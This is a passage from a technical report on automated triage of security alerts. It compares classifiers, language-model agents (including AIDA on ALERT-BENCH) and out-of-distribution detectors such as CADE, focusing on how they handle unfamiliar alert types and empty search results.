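This can also happen to existing categories. If a client's last alert in a category came 31 days ago, all three rates are 0. The developers tried a 60-day window but dropped it because its values closely followed those of the 30-day window. When a new rule goes live, hundreds of alerts can arrive with a rate of 0 before an analyst resolves the first one.

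Turcotte and colleagues mention a Bayesian prior as a "more principled" alternative. The simplest version would start each category with a few imaginary past alerts, a typical share of which led to investigations. In the Sophos dataset, 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts (13.5%) led to investigations, so a prior worth 10 alerts would add 1.35 to each category's number investigated and 10 to its number resolved.

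| Alerts investigated, out of those resolved | Rate without a prior | Rate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 6.8% |
| 0 of 0 | set to 0% | 13.5% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21.4% |

The prior distinguishes a category with no record from one with a reassuring record, but someone has to choose its value. AACT itself had closed 728,834 of the alerts in the dataset. A prior based on the remaining 474,034 would start a new category at their investigation rate of 34% instead of 13.5%, though neither figure is the rate for new categories.

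Standard software offers this kind of smoothing. scikit-learn-contrib's *Target Encoder* blends each category's average with the overall average, and uses the overall average alone for a category absent from training. An encoder in scikit-learn can set the amount of blending from the data. But using the overall average does not necessarily keep an alert open. If an alert's final score stayed at 13.5%, a system with a threshold of 30% would close it.

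### Does the zero mean that AACT closes new types?

The zero alone does not show this. AACT also uses the number of alerts in the category that day, the share that analysts have resolved, and the time since the category last appeared for the client and for the users and machines involved. With these inputs, it can distinguish 0 of 0 from 0 of 400. The developers included measures of newness because analysts consider newness during triage. If analysts tended to investigate first appearances, the trees could learn to score those alerts highly.

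The training data is also less skewed towards "harmless" than in the earlier example. The developers remove the alerts that AACT closed so that the model does not learn from its own decisions, and 34% of the remaining alerts had led to investigations.

A category that is new to one client may have a long record at others, which the rate across all clients would reflect. If it is new to every client, it has no such record and no time since last appearance, so the software needs a rule for handling missing values, and that rule again affects the score.

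AACT scores all incoming alerts. Turcotte and colleagues describe no rule, in their evaluation or deployment, that exempts alert types without history or sends them to an analyst. The closest thing to a safeguard is the sampling that Sophos uses to measure mistakes.

### How Sophos measured the 1.36%

Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, and their decisions show which closures would have been wrong. The sample deliberately over-represents rare categories. This review makes wrong closures much less likely to go unnoticed, and it provides labels for future training that would be missing if AACT had closed those alerts automatically.

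The sample measures agreement with analysts, who can be wrong. An alert counts as a false negative if it belonged in an investigation, even if no attack was confirmed. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert also produced other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Sophos traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled, so neither points to a problem with new categories. But people reported these two cases only afterwards, and any incident that nobody noticed would be missing from the count.

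The false-negative rate also depends on the threshold and the data, and the 1.36% comes from one company's threshold, clients and alerts over six months. In tests on past Sophos alerts, a threshold that removed 34% of alerts from the queue gave a rate of 1.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, AACT missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. On a public dataset from simulated networks, the same threshold closed about 95% of alerts and missed 9%.

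### What the average leaves out

The Sophos dataset contained 4,002 alert categories, and 2,246 of them accounted for 99.8% of the alerts. The other 1,756 had about 2,400 alerts between them, or roughly 1.4 each over six months. Some of these were formatting errors rather than real categories, but a garbled name still separates a familiar alert type from its history and can reset its investigation rate to 0.

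If 13.5% of those 2,400 alerts, about 325, deserved investigation and AACT closed them all, its overall false-negative rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy is even less informative, because a classifier that was right about every alert in the common categories and wrong about every alert in the rare ones would still be 99.8% accurate.

Sampling by category only partly fills this gap. If a category produced one alert in six months, an analyst can tell whether closing that alert was right, but not how often closing such alerts would be right. Combining the categories into one overall figure also requires weighting each by its volume, so the common categories dominate again.

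A team can get a usable figure by grouping the rare categories. With about 325 alerts worth investigating in the group, analysts who reviewed all of it could estimate its false-negative rate to within five or six percentage points. The team could also divide alerts by the number of earlier decisions on their category, keeping those with none separate. Ndichu and Ozawa made a similar split, and their model sent forward a much smaller share of the important alerts with new signatures than of those with known ones. Sophos's single rate of 1.36% could hide a similar gap.

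## What do language-model agents do when they find little evidence?

Unlike a classifier with fixed inputs, a language-model agent can search for evidence beyond what the alert contains. After each search, it decides whether to search again, close the alert or escalate it.

The agent can't know from general training whether this company's personnel software created the account behind Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert, but it can search for the record of the account's creation. A record naming the personnel software would be positive evidence of a harmless explanation. If the search returns nothing, the agent must still decide what to do with the alert.

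### How much an empty search proves

An empty search is evidence of harmless activity only if the search would probably have found traces of an attack. Suppose an alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, and the search would find traces of 90% of attacks and nothing for harmless activity. An empty result lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $100,000, closing the alert is cheaper on average than escalating it. But if the agent searches in the wrong place, it will find nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 and escalating is cheaper.

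The agent sees the same empty result whether no matching events exist or the search missed them. For example, a search on the userName field would miss IAM Identity Center sign-ins recorded after AWS dropped that field. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites research in which agents treated empty results as data, and other research in which explicit error messages stopped them from making up answers. A search tool can't give such a message here because it can't detect the failure.

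### Five methods on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test how agents gather evidence. It replays the logs of a four-day attack scenario through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert, chooses its own searches, and then must close or escalate the alert.

The researchers tested five methods on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. All five ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in a single pass. ReAct makes up to five, using each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine criticises and revises its first decision. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers questions to check its first decision before revising it.

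The false-negative rates ranged from 40.4% for Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, to 70.2% for CoVe, even though CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert.

The results depended heavily on whether the searches found anything. For three of the methods, the share of attack alerts that the agent wrongly closed was:

| Method | No search returned records | At least one search returned records |
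|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

Across all five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts without having found any records. They were right 937 times (82%) and wrong 211 times. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closed alerts, almost the same as the 18.0% in the whole sample, so the empty searches had done almost nothing to separate attacks from harmless activity.

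Further searching often made matters worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused this drop, since an obscure attack may both leave fewer records and look more innocent. However, on the 120 attack alerts for which both systems found records, ReAct escalated about as many as Direct-Prompt (79 and 85). ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records much more often.

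*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested the effect of missing evidence more directly by withholding records from tool-using agents. Withholding a record affected the agents' actions less than a requester's claim that someone had already checked it.

In 391 of the 602 wrong closures in ALERT-BENCH, at least one search had returned records, so empty searches do not explain every miss. The agents also closed alerts on too little evidence. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before it closed an alert and 1.24 before it escalated one.

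### Checking its own work

Asking the same model to review its decisions did not help. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. The model made most of the Self-Refine changes without seeing any new record, so it was usually reinterpreting what it had already read.

Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks CoVe caught fell from 121 to 67. If a missed attack costs thousands of times as much as a review, CoVe's errors are much more serious than Self-Refine's.

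The five methods often missed different attacks, and all five missed only 26. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any method did would have caught the other 199, for a false-negative rate of 11.6%. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, sending analysts about 27% of the sample, and would have had to run all five methods on every alert.

### AIDA and stronger evidence for closure

Tsegai and colleagues responded to these failures with AIDA, which divides an investigation among four components. The Strategist chooses searches. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs them and notes whether each search found records, found nothing or failed. The Strategist then commits to an answer. The Adversary challenges that answer using the evidence, without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge then decides or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

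The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may close one only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closure. The developers tell the agents that a lack of supporting events does not make an alert harmless, and that the text of the alert may be the only trace of a scan.

On the same 1,247 alerts, also with GPT-4.1, AIDA's false-negative rate was 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, but 218 of those 230 alerts were attacks. The other 12 came from 1,022 harmless alerts, so at the same rates a SOC with very few attacks would send analysts little more than 1% of its alerts. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

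AIDA never decided on an attack alert before finding some record. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the other methods made about the same number before either decision.

The seven attacks it missed were all three service-scanning alerts, one of the two privilege-escalation alerts (attempts to gain wider permissions), and three of the 220 alerts from the two common stages of the attack. The rare stages had too few alerts to support a conclusion. Three of the seven misses had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number, so it could not have distinguished them by the text alone.

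### Where the improvement came from

AIDA's lower false-negative rate did not come from its most distinctive features, the challenge and the separate Judge. With GPT-4.1, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist would have closed.

The improvement in attack detection must therefore have come from the Strategist's stage. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Its instructions about searches that find nothing and the consequences of closing an alert may explain this, but no experiment changed only those instructions. The developers also adjusted AIDA's prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have helped.

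The Adversary rated the strength of each of its challenges from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.2 or lower for all seven missed attacks and all 12 false alarms, so sending strongly challenged decisions to an analyst would not have caught any of these remaining errors either.

Deciding when an investigation is complete enough is also hard. In one example, the alert was for a successful email login, and the search found seven such logins to the same account within three minutes. The Strategist proposed that this was an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The Judge closed the alert because the records showed no failed logins and no link to an attack. The closure was correct, but an intruder who already had the password could also log in without a failed attempt.

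In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts and missed the other through a mistake of this kind. The Strategist searched for a web path that the attacker had requested only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge all treated this as enough to close the alert.

### Thin evidence and unfamiliar alert types

ALERT-BENCH tests what agents do when they find little evidence, but it does not test them on alert types that their training didn't cover. Its logs come from web servers, email logins and other common systems that GPT-4.1's training data probably covered extensively.

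The agents lacked local history, which would have been very valuable in this sample. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest, catching 97.8% of attacks with no false alarms. That is slightly better than AIDA, and it requires no log reading. But the shortcut depends on already knowing which rules' alerts were attacks, and a SOC doesn't know this for a new rule such as the EMAIL_OTP one.

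The comparison of the five methods also covers only one scenario and one older model, with one run per alert and no option to pause. AIDA's Judge could request more evidence, but with GPT-4.1 it decided every case in the first round. The researchers tested other models only with AIDA, and their results varied widely. The small Qwen3.5 9B performed as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert sample, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of attacks.

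*SIR-Bench*, the Amazon Web Services benchmark, gives a more favourable picture. Its developers replayed attacks in cloud accounts and tested their own agent on 794 cases. The agent detected 97.1% of attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. But the security engineers who reviewed the cases removed those with too little forensic evidence and made sure each false alarm had a clear innocent explanation. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases in which a search that finds nothing is most misleading.

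The closest case is malicious file execution, where the agent has little evidence because its cloud logs do not record what programs do inside a machine. It detected 96.3% of these attacks but dismissed only 47.8% of false alarms, so it seems to have leaned towards escalation, unlike the methods in ALERT-BENCH. The category rates are somewhat uncertain because they imply about 100 false alarms in total, but the reported number is 85.

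### When the agent can leave a case open

An agent that must either close or escalate an alert can't report that the evidence is insufficient. Eilertsen and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer when they tested four models on an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". They ran each model 100 times with a web server's logs from an attack and 100 times with its logs from a quiet period.

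When the models were given only the alert and a short summary of network activity, their defaults differed. GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" every time, and Gemma 3 returned "benign" every time, including in the attack runs. Qwen3 returned "benign" in 35% of the attack runs. All four models had the same instructions, so a team could change the system's default just by changing the model.

Searching the logs helped a lot. GPT-5-mini then identified the attack in every run, and Gemma 3 did so in 81% of runs. But GPT-5-mini still answered "uncertain" in every run on the harmless logs, even though it requested a second round of searches in 98 of those runs. If uncertain cases go to analysts, it would not have missed the attack, but analysts would still have had to review every case. The repeated runs measure consistency on a single attack, not accuracy across many alerts.

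A more recent test outside security suggests that newer models still close cases too readily. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models the files of accident and vehicle-defect investigations. Closing one of these cases means stating a cause as established, so the test measures overconfidence rather than a preference for harmless explanations.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. In another test, removing the evidence a conclusion rested on lowered the model's closure rate by only 7 percentage points more than removing the same number of other items did. The model evidently kept closing many cases without that evidence.

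Training a much smaller model on careful investigations increased that difference to 26 points. The trained model left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open, but it closed only 44.9% of the cases it should have closed. Further training on the closing decision alone raised the share of cases it correctly closed to 81.2%, although its decisions then depended less on the evidence.

### Newer models on security alerts

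Better general reasoning does not necessarily remove the bias towards closing alerts. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 1,000 Windows alerts from a security company's SOC. The models could read the alert record, including the program's command line and how common the program was, but the test did not include searching for more evidence.

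Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model newer than GPT-4.1, correctly labelled 97.2% of the harmless alerts but only 47.0% of the malicious ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 31.4% of the malicious alerts. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, however, caught 67.2% without any further training.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly outperformed older ones at analysing security incidents. Its benchmark includes 135 alert-triage tasks, but it supplies the evidence file and assumes it is intact. An agent can get much better at reading evidence without getting better at noticing that some is missing.

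### Can the model's confidence trigger an escalation?

A team could close alerts only when the model is confident and send the rest to analysts. Language models compute a probability for each possible next word, so software can use the probability of the label "benign" or "malicious" as a measure of confidence. Khanna and colleagues found that this measure stops working when the model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning concludes that the alert is malicious, the label "malicious" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

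They therefore trained a second model, a *calibrator*, to estimate the probability that the label was correct from the alert, the reasoning and the label. They used two weeks of alerts to set the calibrator's threshold so that 98% of the alerts the system closed were harmless. On the following week's alerts, the system could close 64.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give labels without reasoning.

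The calibrator needed this training. An untrained version gave nearly the same confidence, around 0.73, to everything, so no alert passed the threshold.

The threshold was also less reliable on new data. In the following week, only 90.8% of the alerts the system closed were harmless, so about one in 11 was malicious instead of the intended one in 50. The simpler model's figure fell only from 98.9% to 98.3%. The calibrator let the system close many more alerts, but its confidence was more sensitive to changes in the data. Even the target of one malicious alert in 50 is far above the break-even rate of one in 5,000 in the earlier cost example.

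Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* that their system, AIDR, copes well with out-of-distribution threats, by which they mean alerts from a different dataset. They trained AIDR on web attacks and alerts from several security tools, then tested it on network traffic records. Without further training, the share of high-risk alerts it recognised fell from 93.5% to 68.3%. Training on 500 examples from the new dataset raised the share to 80.1%, but a new alert type has no labelled examples on its first day. The new dataset differed in both record format and attacks, so the result does not isolate the effect of a new rule in a familiar SOC.

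AIDR is designed to pass uncertain alerts to a more general model or to a person. A language model assigns each alert a category and a confidence score from 0 to 1, and AIDR passes the alert on if the score is below a threshold, such as 0.6. Zhao and colleagues expect previously unknown attacks to receive lower scores, but they report no separate test of this. The categories include "Other", so the model could place an unfamiliar alert there with high confidence, and AIDR would not pass it on.

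## How can a system detect that an alert is unfamiliar?

A system can treat unfamiliar alerts differently only if it can detect that they are unfamiliar. Most detection methods score each alert by how much it differs from the training data, and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The methods range from a simple list to neural networks trained for the purpose, and each misses some kind of novelty.

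### Checking the rule identifier

In the simplest method, the company keeps a list of the rule identifiers in the classifier's training data, and the software looks up each alert's identifier before scoring it. This requires no model or threshold, because the identifier is either on the list or not. The identifier for Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert would not be on the list, so the software could escalate or pause the alert instead of closing it on a score of 0.08.

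Checking each alert's identifier against those from the training period catches every new identifier. On Ndichu and Ozawa's network alerts, this lookup would have flagged all 7,658 important alerts with new identifiers, most of which the classifier failed to forward. It would not have flagged the roughly 4,000 other important alerts that the classifier missed, because their identifiers had appeared in the training period.

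The lookup misses changes that leave the identifier the same, such as when maintainers rewrite a rule's conditions, a new log format empties one of the alert's fields, or a new attack technique triggers an old rule. A team can catch rewritten rules by storing each identifier with a hash, a short code computed from the rule's text that changes whenever the text does. But correcting a spelling mistake would also make a rule count as new, and a team can't hash rules whose text the vendor doesn't disclose.

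A team also learns very little about an alert type from a single past alert. It could treat an identifier as unfamiliar until analysts have resolved a minimum number of its alerts, such as 50.

### Scores from the classifier's own output

If an alert changes but keeps its old identifier, the software has to use the rest of the alert to notice the change. Checking the classifier's output takes the least computation. The system flags an alert when the *maximum class probability*, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, falls below a threshold such as 0.8. Chow's reject rule uses the same quantity.

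This method misses alerts that fit one known class badly and the others even worse. The earlier alert with raw scores of −5, −8 and −9 got a 93.6% probability of being harmless, so the method would not flag it as unfamiliar.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that flagging alerts whose highest class probability is below a threshold can catch familiar alerts and miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose that among alerts with certain features, 60% come from a kind of activity absent from the training data, 38% are harmless, 1% are password guessing and 1% are malware. A classifier that has learned only the three known classes divides all the probability among them, so it gives "harmless" 38/40, or 95%. Among alerts with other features, the new activity never occurs, 70% are harmless and the other two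 classes have 15% each, so the classifier gives "harmless" 70%. A threshold of 80% would flag the second group, which is entirely familiar, and pass the first, which is mostly unfamiliar.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on the maximum probability gives the right decisions. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and they also call this method a remarkably effective baseline in practice.

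*Energy scores* go back to the raw scores, before softmax discards their overall level. With three classes, the energy is

*E* = −log(exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + exp(*f*₃))

where log is the natural logarithm. High energy means that no class fits well. The alert with raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of about −5.1, and the one with −5, −8 and −9 has an energy of about 4.9. Their class probabilities are identical, but any threshold between these two values separates them. A team would usually set the threshold from known alerts, for example at the level that 95% of them stay below.

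Energy fails to detect an unfamiliar alert that produces high raw scores. In the earlier example of a network whose "harmless" score rises by 3 at every step away from the training data, the energy after five steps is about −15, which makes the alert look more familiar than either alert above. Narasimhan and colleagues similarly point out that the highest raw score, which is closely related to energy, can fail because it contains no information about what unfamiliar cases look like.

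### Distance and reconstruction error

A distance score measures how far a new alert lies from the centre of the nearest known class. Each alert is a point whose coordinates are its input values, and a class's centre is the average of its training alerts. An alert might count as unfamiliar if it lies farther from its nearest centre than 95% of known alerts do. Extreme inputs, which can give a ReLU network very high confidence, lie far from every centre and so get a high distance score. DeepCASE uses a distance test to decide which alerts to leave unscored.

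The method misses novelty in a field that contributes little to the total. If one field counts bytes sent and varies by thousands, a change from 0 to 1 in a yes-or-no field barely affects the total. Rescaling the fields helps, but when an alert has hundreds of them, differences in the irrelevant ones can still outweigh a difference in the one that matters.

*Reconstruction error* comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The network learns to rebuild the training alerts, so it should do worse on anything unlike them. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, and the system might flag an alert as unfamiliar when its score is higher than those of 99% of known alerts.

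Because this score averages the error over all inputs, it can also hide a large error in a decisive field. Every training alert has a 1 in one of the columns for alert type, but the EMAIL_OTP alert has only zeros. Suppose the autoencoder wrongly puts 0.9 in one of those columns and rebuilds everything else perfectly. The squared error in that column is 0.81, but the average over 400 inputs is only about 0.002. An ordinary alert with small errors in many columns could easily score higher. The method also misses new combinations of familiar values if the network rebuilds them well.

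### How CADE works

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *CADE* that distance loses its meaning in data with many inputs, and that an ordinary autoencoder has trouble representing the training data accurately because it ignores the labels. Their detector uses the labels to learn a better distance measure.

CADE starts with an autoencoder and adds a penalty for pairs of training samples, which gathers each class into a tight group away from the others. This is called *contrastive* learning. If two samples a distance *d* apart in the compressed space belong to the same class, the penalty is *d*². If they belong to different classes, it is (*m* − *d*)² when *d* is less than a chosen margin *m*, and zero otherwise. For example, if *m* is 10, the penalty is 9 for two password-guessing alerts that lie 3 apart, and 49 for a password-guessing alert and a malware alert at the same distance.

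CADE then finds the centre of each class and measures how far each training sample lies from it. Some classes are more spread out than others, so one fixed distance limit would not suit them all. CADE therefore uses the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median amount by which the samples' distances differ from the class's median distance. A new sample's score for the class is the difference between its distance from the centre and the class's median distance, divided by the MAD.

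Here is the calculation for an invented alert and two classes with five training alerts each:

| | Password guessing | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Training alerts' distances from the centre | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Median distance | 1.0 | 3 |
| Differences from the median | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 3 |
| MAD | 0.1 | 1 |
| New alert's distance | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New alert's score | 10 | 4 |

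CADE flags the alert because its lowest score across the classes, 4, exceeds the threshold of 3.5. If the alert had been 5.0 from the malware centre instead of 7.0, its malware score would have been 2 and CADE would not have flagged it. The alert would still have been closer to the password-guessing centre, but that class is so compact that a distance of 2.0 is far outside its normal range.

The threshold of 3.5 is a rule of thumb. CADE also multiplies the MAD by a constant, which the example sets to 1. Statisticians often use about 1.48, and that value would have reduced the score from 4 to 2.7, leaving the alert unflagged.

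### CADE's original tests

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families and on 130,702 network flows (records of connections between machines) from harmless traffic and three kinds of attack. In each run, they left one family or attack out of the training data and included it only in the test data.

The CADE evaluation used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Precision is the share of inspected samples that belong to the unseen class, and recall is the share of the unseen class that an analyst finds. CADE's average F1 was 0.96 on both datasets, one of apps and one of network flows. Transcend, an earlier detector, scored 0.80 on the apps and 0.65 on the flows. An autoencoder with CADE's distance test but without its contrastive penalty scored 0.72 on the apps and 0.74 on the flows. This comparison supports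 contrastive training but doesn't test reconstruction error as a way to detect unfamiliar samples.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would perform in practice. Each F1 is calculated at the best cutoff on a ranked list, which an analyst could find only by knowing the correct labels. Judging by the class sizes, unseen attacks also made up between about 28% and 71% of the network test data. The same detector would have much lower precision in a SOC where unfamiliar attacks are rare.

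Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on a security company's collection of Windows malware. Trained on 10 families, it detected 153 of 160 unseen families, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, the F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because of new variants of known families, some of which lay further from the training data than the unseen families did. Yang and colleagues count these variants as false positives, but a SOC might want to see them because the behaviour of a known family has changed.

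Each training family in the Windows test had at least 298 samples, whereas the rare alert categories at Sophos averaged fewer than two alerts. CADE's score can't be computed when the MAD is zero, as it is for any category with only one alert. A SOC would have to combine such categories into larger classes or rely on the identifier lookup for them.

### Combining the risk of error with unfamiliarity

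A familiar alert can also be hard to classify. Repeated failed logins may come from an employee who has forgotten a password or from an intruder guessing it, and even thousands of past examples may not be enough to tell which. A system should sometimes withhold its answer in these cases too. *Selective classification with out-of-distribution data* addresses unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous familiar ones together.

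Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best rule by comparing the loss from answering with the loss from withholding an answer. For a given set of features, let *p*ᵢₙ be how common those features are among familiar alerts and *p*ₒᵤₜ how common they are among unfamiliar ones. Let *r* be the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if an alert with those features is familiar.

Answering costs *r* × *p*ᵢₙ for mistakes on familiar alerts, plus *w* × *p*ₒᵤₜ for unfamiliar alerts that the classifier should have left alone, where *w* is the weight of that mistake. Withholding costs *t* × *p*ᵢₙ, because a person must then handle familiar alerts that the classifier could have answered. Dividing everything by *p*ᵢₙ gives the rule. The system should withhold its answer when

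*r* + *w* × (*p*ₒᵤₜ / *p*ᵢₙ) > *t*

The fraction is a *likelihood ratio*. It is large when the alert's features are much more common among unfamiliar alerts than among familiar ones.

With *w* at 0.1 and *t* at 0.15, four invented alerts would come out as follows:

| Alert | Risk of error | Likelihood ratio | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Answer |
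| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | Withhold |
| Unfamiliar, with a confident classifier | 0.01 | 20 | 2.01 | Withhold |
| Slightly ambiguous and slightly unusual | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.18 | Withhold |

No threshold on the risk of error alone could separate the clear alert from the unfamiliar one, and no threshold on the likelihood ratio alone could separate the clear alert from the ambiguous one, because the two alerts in each pair have the same value. Separate thresholds of 0.15 for the risk and 1.5 for the ratio would catch the ambiguous and unfamiliar alerts but miss the slightly unusual one, whose moderate problems justify caution only when the system combines them.

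In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) reached a rule of the same form and concluded that no method with a single score can do both jobs as well. Their proof also allows some mistakes to count as worse than others, so a SOC could treat a missed attack as thousands of times worse than a needless review when it calculates the risk of error.

The likelihood ratio is hard to obtain because it requires knowing what unfamiliar alerts look like. Franc and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data recorded while the classifier is in use, which contain both familiar and unfamiliar cases. A second model learns to distinguish the recorded cases from the training data. Features much more common in the recorded cases than in the training data probably indicate unfamiliar cases.

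In tests on images, this method outperformed existing detectors. For the cloud-login rule, it would start to help only after the recordings included some EMAIL_OTP alerts. The recordings would contain none at ten o'clock on Monday, but after a week with 5,000 of them, the type would stand out clearly.

Narasimhan and colleagues offer a version that needs no unfamiliar examples. It combines existing scores for the risk of error and for unfamiliarity. For example, a team could pair the classifier's maximum probability with a distance score like CADE's. The result depends on how well the unfamiliarity score stands in for the likelihood ratio.

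### Does confidence stay reliable as data change?

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) presents AURORA, a framework for testing the scores that classifiers use to choose cases for human review. It measures whether these scores rank wrong answers as less certain than right ones, and whether the ranking holds over time.

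The main test used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Herzog and colleagues trained ten malware classifiers on the apps from 2021. For each later month, they ran the classifiers on that month's apps, provided labels for 400 of them, chosen mostly because their classifications were uncertain, and then retrained the classifiers. The results cover 30 months from July 2022 and are averaged over five runs. They compare 16 combinations of classifier and score, including four versions of Transcendent, which uses conformal prediction.

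With every score, most of the errors fell outside the 400 apps ranked least certain each month. Those 400 contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of the month's errors, depending on the score, while 400 apps chosen at random would have contained about 11.7%.

CADE's distance score did particularly badly on the apps that looked most ordinary. Among the 1% of apps with the lowest distance scores, the classifier was wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical error rate of about 8.1% across the classifiers for all apps. A team that skipped review for these apps would have left an unusually error-prone group unchecked.

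Withholding answers did not reliably help either. Each month, Herzog and colleagues used scores from the previous six months to set a threshold that would send about 400 apps to a person. In nine of the 16 combinations, F1 for malware detection was lower on the remaining apps than on all apps. In those nine, filtering by score removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors.

The choice of score could improve or worsen the same classifier's performance. For a classifier called HCC, an ordinary confidence score lowered F1 from 39.1% to 25.8%, while a score based on comparison with similar training apps raised it to 43.2%. But the ordinary score put more of the errors among the 400 least certain apps, so neither F1 nor the placement of errors was enough on its own to choose between the two scores.

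In 13 of the 16 combinations, the scores also became worse over time at distinguishing errors from correct answers. The thresholds did not keep the amount of review steady, and one CADE-based classifier referred 23.6% of apps on average, about twice the target. A SOC would notice the extra work, but it would need labels for unreviewed alerts to notice that the scores had become worse.

These results do not overturn CADE's original ones, because Yang and colleagues tested whether the score could find families missing from the training data, while AURORA tests whether it can find the classifier's mistakes. Herzog and colleagues also used an adapted version of CADE. On three older collections of apps, some classifiers kept or improved their accuracy. The evidence about alerts is also indirect, because an app is a file with thousands of fixed features, while an alert describes an event whose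 meaning depends on the company.

### A test with unseen malware traffic

Network traffic is a little closer to alerts, since many detection rules work on it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (2025), Meiri, Dubin and colleagues trained a classifier to separate harmless flows from malicious ones, using only the size and direction of 100 packets per flow. It was 98% accurate on known kinds of traffic, but accuracy fell to 73% when the test data also included malware from a separate collection.

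They then added two detectors. ODIN uses the maximum class probability, after rescaling the raw scores and slightly changing the input to make known and unknown cases easier to separate. GradBP measures how strongly the network would adjust itself if it continued training on the new flow. The researchers varied the thresholds to see how the results changed with the share of all flows rejected:

| Share of all flows rejected | Unseen flows rejected (ODIN) | Unseen flows rejected (GradBP) | Known flows rejected (ODIN) | Known flows rejected (GradBP) |
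|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 41% | 33% |

GradBP was clearly better when the system could reject many flows, but there was almost no difference at a 10% rejection rate. A ranking of detectors at one rejection rate may therefore not hold for a SOC that can handle a different rate.

The classifier labelled most of the missed flows harmless, which is the kind of miss a SOC would fear. At its most accurate setting, ODIN missed 661 flows from the unseen collection, and the classifier labelled 659 of them harmless. Some of those labels may have been correct, because that collection also included harmless traffic from the same sources as the training data. With GradBP at a rejection rate of 30%, the classifier labelled 193 of the 362 missed flows harmless.

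In another test, the classifier had an extra "unknown" class and was trained on examples from the collection meant to be unseen. It rejected 86% of the collection's test flows and only 2% of known flows. Recognising a new kind of traffic is much easier with examples of it, but a new rule has none at first.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a SOC than in this test, where the reported rates imply that about a quarter of the flows came from the unseen collection. If only 1% of a SOC's alerts were unfamiliar, and a detector flagged 82% of those and 12% of familiar ones, only about one in 15 flagged alerts would be unfamiliar. With 24,000 alerts a day, the detector would wrongly flag about 2,850 familiar ones. Reviewing those at eight minutes each would take about 380 hours.

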